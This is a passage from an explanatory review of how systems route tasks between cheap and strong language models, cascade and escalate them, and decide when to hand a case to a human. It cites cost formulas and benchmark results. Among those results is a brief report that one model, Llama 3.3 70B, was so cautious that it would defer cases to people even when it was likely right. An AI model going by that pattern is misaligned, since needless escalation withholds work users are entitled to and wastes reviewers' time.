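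Shared errors also weaken majority voting between models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

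## Can a system tell which tasks to escalate?

A stronger model can help only with the tasks it receives, so a system has to choose which ones to escalate. A router chooses before any attempt, usually from the task description alone. A cascade lets a cheap model answer first and escalates if the answer looks wrong. On a long task, a system can also decide after seeing the cheap model's first steps.

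Suppose the cheap model costs c₁ per attempt and succeeds with probability p₁, and the strong model costs c₂. A cascade always pays c₁, and pays c₂ only when the cheap model fails, so its average cost is

c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂.

Going straight to the strong model costs c₂. Trying the cheap model first therefore saves money when

c₁ < p₁c₂.

With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 8 and p₁ = 0.6, the cascade costs 1 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.2, about half as much as the strong model. With p₁ = 0.1, as in the previous section's example, it costs 8.2, slightly more than the strong model. The two options cost the same at p₁ = 0.125.

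If a free and reliable checker is available, a router can't help much, because a failed cheap attempt adds only 1 to the bill and a successful one saves 7. On the split benchmark, where the cheap model solves half the tasks 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, a cascade costs 5 per task. A router that sent every hard task straight to the strong model would reduce this to 4.7.

The router's accuracy matters much more without a checker. Suppose the strong model solves 95% of both halves, and the router sends half of all tasks to each model, at an average cost of 4.5. The system solves 95% of the benchmark if the router sends every hard task to the strong model, 86% if it sorts 80% of tasks correctly, 72.5% if it sorts at random and 50% if it sorts every task incorrectly. Router accuracy would make no difference on the even benchmark, where the cheap model has a 50% chance on every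 task and all four routers would score 72.5%.

### Three early systems

FrugalGPT (2023) is a cascade. As Moslem, Kacmajor and colleagues describe it in *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026), a trained scorer rates each model's answer, and the system returns the first answer that passes that model's threshold. FrugalGPT uses training data to find the model order and thresholds that give the highest accuracy within a budget.

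AutoMix (2023) has the small model check its own answer, and a learned router uses the result to decide whether to escalate. RouteLLM (2024) chooses between a weak and a strong model before either answers. Its routers learn from human preferences between models' answers.

### One rule for routing and cascading

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, treat both methods as versions of the same decision. A router estimates the quality qᵢ and cost cᵢ of each model's answer, and picks the model with the highest value of

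qᵢ − λcᵢ,

where λ sets how much a unit of cost matters compared with quality. A cascade makes this choice repeatedly. After each answer, it updates the estimates and compares stopping with running one or more further models. Their own method, cascade routing, also drops the fixed order, so it can start with any model and skip others.

In one of their examples, the models cost 0.5 and 1 and have estimated qualities of 0.5 and 0.8. If λ is 1, their scores are 0 and −0.2, so the cheaper model goes first. Suppose its answer is very long and its confidence is 30%. The quality estimates fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and the cost estimates double to 1 and 2. Running the second model would add 0.3 in quality for a cost of 2. The system stops if λ is 1 but continues if λ is 0.1, because 0.3 is more than 0.1 × 2.

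Dekoninck and colleagues prove that strategies of this form are optimal, but only for the estimates they receive. A router needs good estimates before any model answers, while a cascade needs estimates that become much better after an answer, since otherwise the system could have picked the right model at the start.

A test on RouterBench, a collection of questions with recorded answers from eleven models, measured the effect of estimate quality by adding random noise to the true quality and cost. Each method's score was its average quality over a range of budgets. With five models and little noise, cascade routing scored 84.3, compared with 69.2 for a simple mix of models that ignores the individual question. With a lot of noise, cascade routing scored 72.7, so its lead shrank from 15 points to 3.5.

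On real tasks, the better method depended on when good information was available:

| Method | SWE-Bench, ten models | Mathematics and code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple mix of models | 40.5 | 45.2 |
| Routing | 40.5 | 58.2 |
| Cascade with fixed thresholds | 38.5 | 47.0 |
| Improved cascade | 53.2 | 48.7 |
| Cascade routing | 54.2 | 58.2 |

On SWE-Bench, the cascade used the benchmark's tests to check each answer, so it had perfect information about whether an attempt had succeeded. On mathematics and code, the estimator was given the benchmark each question came from, so it could pick the specialised model in advance. Few users have either kind of information. On other question sets, where the estimates relied on the models' token probabilities, cascade routing led the other methods by at most 1.2 points.

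### Routers compared with one good model

A router is worth having only if it beats sending every task to the same good model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, made this comparison with 20 models of about 7 billion parameters on 15 datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the average scores:

| How the system picks a model | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 48.8% |
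| RouterDC, the weakest router | 61.3% |
| Best single model for everything | 68.0% |
| Avengers, the best router | 71.9% |
| Best single model for each dataset | 73.1% |
| A correct model whenever one exists | 91.6% |

The last row, called the oracle, is an upper limit that requires knowing the results in advance. Even the best router did slightly worse than picking one model per dataset, so it may have learned to tell mathematics from code without learning much about which individual questions were hard. On 410 questions that at most three models answered correctly, Avengers answered only 24.6% correctly.

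With 13 leading models to choose from, the best router scored about 4% higher in relative terms than GPT-5, the best single model, or matched it at 31.7% lower cost. The commercial router OpenRouter, which used its own pool of models, scored 24.7% lower than GPT-5 in relative terms.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, found the same pattern with 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. One of them simply looks up the most similar training questions and copies the choice that worked on those questions. The best routers were still 11 to 29 points below the oracle.

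Questions that few models could answer made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of that gap. The routers hardly changed their choices on these questions and kept favouring the models with the best overall scores.

Chance explains little of the gap. When Lu and colleagues sampled ten answers per question on one benchmark and used the majority verdict, the oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. Training on 13 times as many questions, with a larger text encoder and full fine-tuning, raised accuracy by just 1.24 points. A question's wording may not reveal which model will fail on it, and Lu and colleagues suggest letting routers see part of an attempt.

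### Checking the answer after routing

Moslem and colleagues combine routing with a check of the answer. Their system groups similar questions and sends each group to the model with the best balance of error and cost. A small classifier then estimates the chance that each answer from a cheap model is correct, and the system escalates the question if that chance is below 50%.

On TeleMath, a set of telecommunications mathematics problems, routing alone scored 58.9% and the full system scored 64.2%. The model that received the escalated questions, Qwen3-30B, scored 67.3% when it answered every question.

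Sending more questions to a stronger model raises accuracy even if the questions are poorly chosen. Moslem and colleagues therefore compared the classifier with escalating the same number of questions at random. TeleQnA is a telecommunications quiz, and AIME is the mathematics competition from earlier sections.

| Answers escalated | TeleMath | TeleQnA | AIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.9% | 66.6% | 74.0% |
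| A random selection | 62.5% | 70.5% | 77.0% |
| The classifier's selection | 64.2% | 73.5% | 83.1% |
| All eligible answers | 69.1% | 76.8% | 85.8% |

On TeleMath, escalating tasks at random would have produced two thirds of the gain, and the classifier's remaining lead could be due to chance. The classifier clearly beat random selection on the other two sets, but on AIME it did no better than escalating the answers with the most tokens first, which scored 84.1%.

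Whether the system saves time depends on how time is measured. It took 19.1 milliseconds per output token, less than Qwen3-30B (29.0) and Gemma 4 26B without reasoning (26.3). But Gemma's answers were much shorter, so it took 36 seconds per question, while the full system took 139. When Moslem and colleagues tuned the system for time per question instead, it took 28 seconds but scored 62.3%, compared with Gemma's 66.3%.

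### When the provider and the user want different models

The company that runs a router pays for computing, while its subscribers pay mainly in waiting time. Mahmood (2026), in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, models this as a game. The provider sets the rule for choosing between a standard and a reasoning model, and the user decides whether to keep trying after a failure. If a solved task is worth V to the user, and an attempt succeeds with probability p and causes a delay that costs the user t, another attempt is worthwhile when

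Vp − t > 0.

When this holds for both models, the user keeps trying, and the provider does best by always using the model with the lower cost per success. Suppose each attempt costs the provider 0.1 with the standard model and 0.8 with the reasoning model, and the user loses 0.3 and 0.6 to delay, respectively. If the success rates are 20% and 80%, the provider's cost per success is 0.5 with the standard model and 1.0 with the reasoning model, so it prefers the standard model. But the user loses 1.5 to delay per success with the standard model and 0.75 with the reasoning model.

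Mahmood finds that cascades are rarely the provider's best policy. However, Mahmood's model assumes that each attempt at a given task has the same known chance of success, so it leaves out the main reason to escalate, which is that a failure gives information about the task.

### Deciding partway through a task

Coding agents usually read files and run tests before they change anything, and this early work may reveal how hard an issue is. In *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a cheap model works for one to four turns, then a second model reads the record and predicts how likely the cheap model is to succeed. If that likelihood is too low, a strong model starts again from the original issue. It doesn't see the cheap model's work, which could bias it towards the same mistakes. *Scrouting* (2026) objects that this discards whatever the cheap model has learned about the code.

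Son and colleagues prove that extra information can't make the best possible decision worse, but their experimental results were mixed. They scored routers on how many issues the system solved across a range of costs. On 100 held-out issues from SWE-bench Verified, reading a partial attempt raised this score from 0.55 to about 0.70 with GPT-5 mini as the cheap model, and from 0.63 to between 0.72 and 0.78 with DeepSeek-V3.2. On a second set of software tasks, reading the attempt lowered the score for GPT-5 mini from 0.63 to between 0.48 and 0.55 and made little difference for DeepSeek.

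The partial attempts also didn't improve the router's predictions of whether the cheap model would succeed. Given one issue the cheap model solved and one it didn't, the router ranked them correctly about 60% of the time, with or without the first turns. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The better routing scores might reflect something else in the record, such as signs that the strong model would do better, but with only 100 issues they could also be partly luck.

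A full attempt by GPT-5 mini cost about 3 cents per issue, compared with 78 cents for Gemini 3 Pro, the strong model. Stopping GPT-5 mini early therefore saves almost nothing. By the cost comparison above, letting it finish would save money even if it succeeded only 5% of the time, provided something could reliably judge the result. Son and colleagues did not compare their router with one that reads the finished attempt.

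*R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) goes further by deciding whether to escalate at every step. A small model proposes several actions, a simple program scores them, and a router estimates the risk that the run will fail. If the risk is too high, a stronger model takes that step. The table shows average results for four small models (7 to 14 billion parameters), with the share of steps that went to the strong model in brackets.

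| Rule for escalating | HumanEval+ | TextWorld, household tasks | TerminalBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 91.9% (0%) | 64.6% (0%) | 81.1% (0%) |
| When the small model is uncertain | 92.9% (0.8%) | 64.6% (0%) | 87.4% (4.1%) |
| Hand-written rules | 97.4% (26.6%) | 98.4% (99.9%) | 95.0% (66.0%) |
| R2V | 94.3% (0.6%) | 98.2% (41.7%) | 93.3% (33.9%) |
| Always | 98.8% (100%) | 98.7% (100%) | 98.1% (100%) |

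On TextWorld, R2V came close to the strong model's success rate while using the strong model for fewer than half of the steps. But this comparison has no control that escalates the same share of steps at random. Random escalation accounted for much of the gain in Moslem and colleagues' study, and on a task with many steps, it might also be enough to get a stuck agent moving again.

A router's mistakes compound over a long task, just as a step-by-step checker's do. In *TwinRouterBench* (2026), one wrongly assigned step was enough to fail a software task, and the score included the cost of that failure. None of the three routers tested saved money on SWE-bench tasks, although two saved more than 80% on three of the other four types of work.

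### Confident mistakes

The second row of the R2V table shows the risk of using a model's own uncertainty to decide when to escalate. The small models failed about a third of the household tasks, but their token probabilities never showed enough uncertainty to trigger an escalation.

If a cheap model gets 40 of 100 answers wrong and is confident in 30 of them, escalating its uncertain answers can fix at most 10 errors, however good the strong model is. This is a serious problem when difficulty is bimodal, because a model that misreads a task the same way every time may also be confident every time. Escalating when a test fails, as Hudes did, avoids the problem if the test isn't based on the same misreading.

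To help decide which tasks to escalate, a model's confidence has to be calibrated and also differ between easy and hard tasks. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. On the split benchmark, a model that reported 50% confidence for every task would be perfectly calibrated, since it solves half of them, but its confidence wouldn't help identify which tasks to escalate.

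### When to ask a person

Suppose a wrong action costs c_w and asking a person costs c_ℓ. Acting on an answer that is right with probability p has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w, so a model should ask when

p < 1 − c_ℓ / c_w.

If an error is four times as bad as asking, the model should ask when its chance of being right is below 75%. At 70%, acting on the answer has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, compared with 1 for asking.

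*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight models decide whether to escalate a case. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers judged a comment toxic. Each prompt included a statistic about similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. After predicting, the model chose whether to act on its prediction or hand the case to a person.

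The models behaved very differently when given the same information. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or ask at an accuracy of about 53%, while GPT-5-nano reached that threshold only at 91%. The threshold was 56% for the smaller of two Qwen3.5 models and 81% for the larger. Llama 3.3 70B was so cautious that a line fitted to its choices put its threshold above 100%. Neither size nor model family predicted how readily a model would ask.

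DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the statistic and used the change in each model's behaviour to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on some loan cases and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some toxic comments.

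They then told two models that an error was four times as bad as asking, and gave them more time to reason. The table shows how often each model made the choice the 75% threshold requires.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No stated cost, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Stated cost and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

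For Qwen, neither reasoning nor the stated cost helped much on its own. Reasoning improved the model's predictions but also made it more likely to act, and the stated cost made little difference unless the model could reason about it.

Fine-tuning Qwen to write out the calculation weighing errors against asking raised its score to nearly 100%, even on a type of decision absent from its training. But the prompt still supplied the accuracy figure. Without it, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time when errors counted four times as heavily as asking. The training taught the model to decide when to ask if it was given an accuracy figure, but not to estimate its own accuracy.

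These experiments used recorded decisions, so no person actually took over a case. The human's decision also counted as correct by definition. If the person is wrong with probability e, asking has an expected cost of c_ℓ + e·c_w, and the threshold falls to

1 − e − c_ℓ / c_w.

If human reviewers are wrong 10% of the time and a mistake still counts four times as much as an escalation, the model should escalate only when its chance of being right is below 65%. The calculation also assumes that a reviewer is available. If the model escalates more tasks than people have time to review, some will have to wait or go without a proper check.
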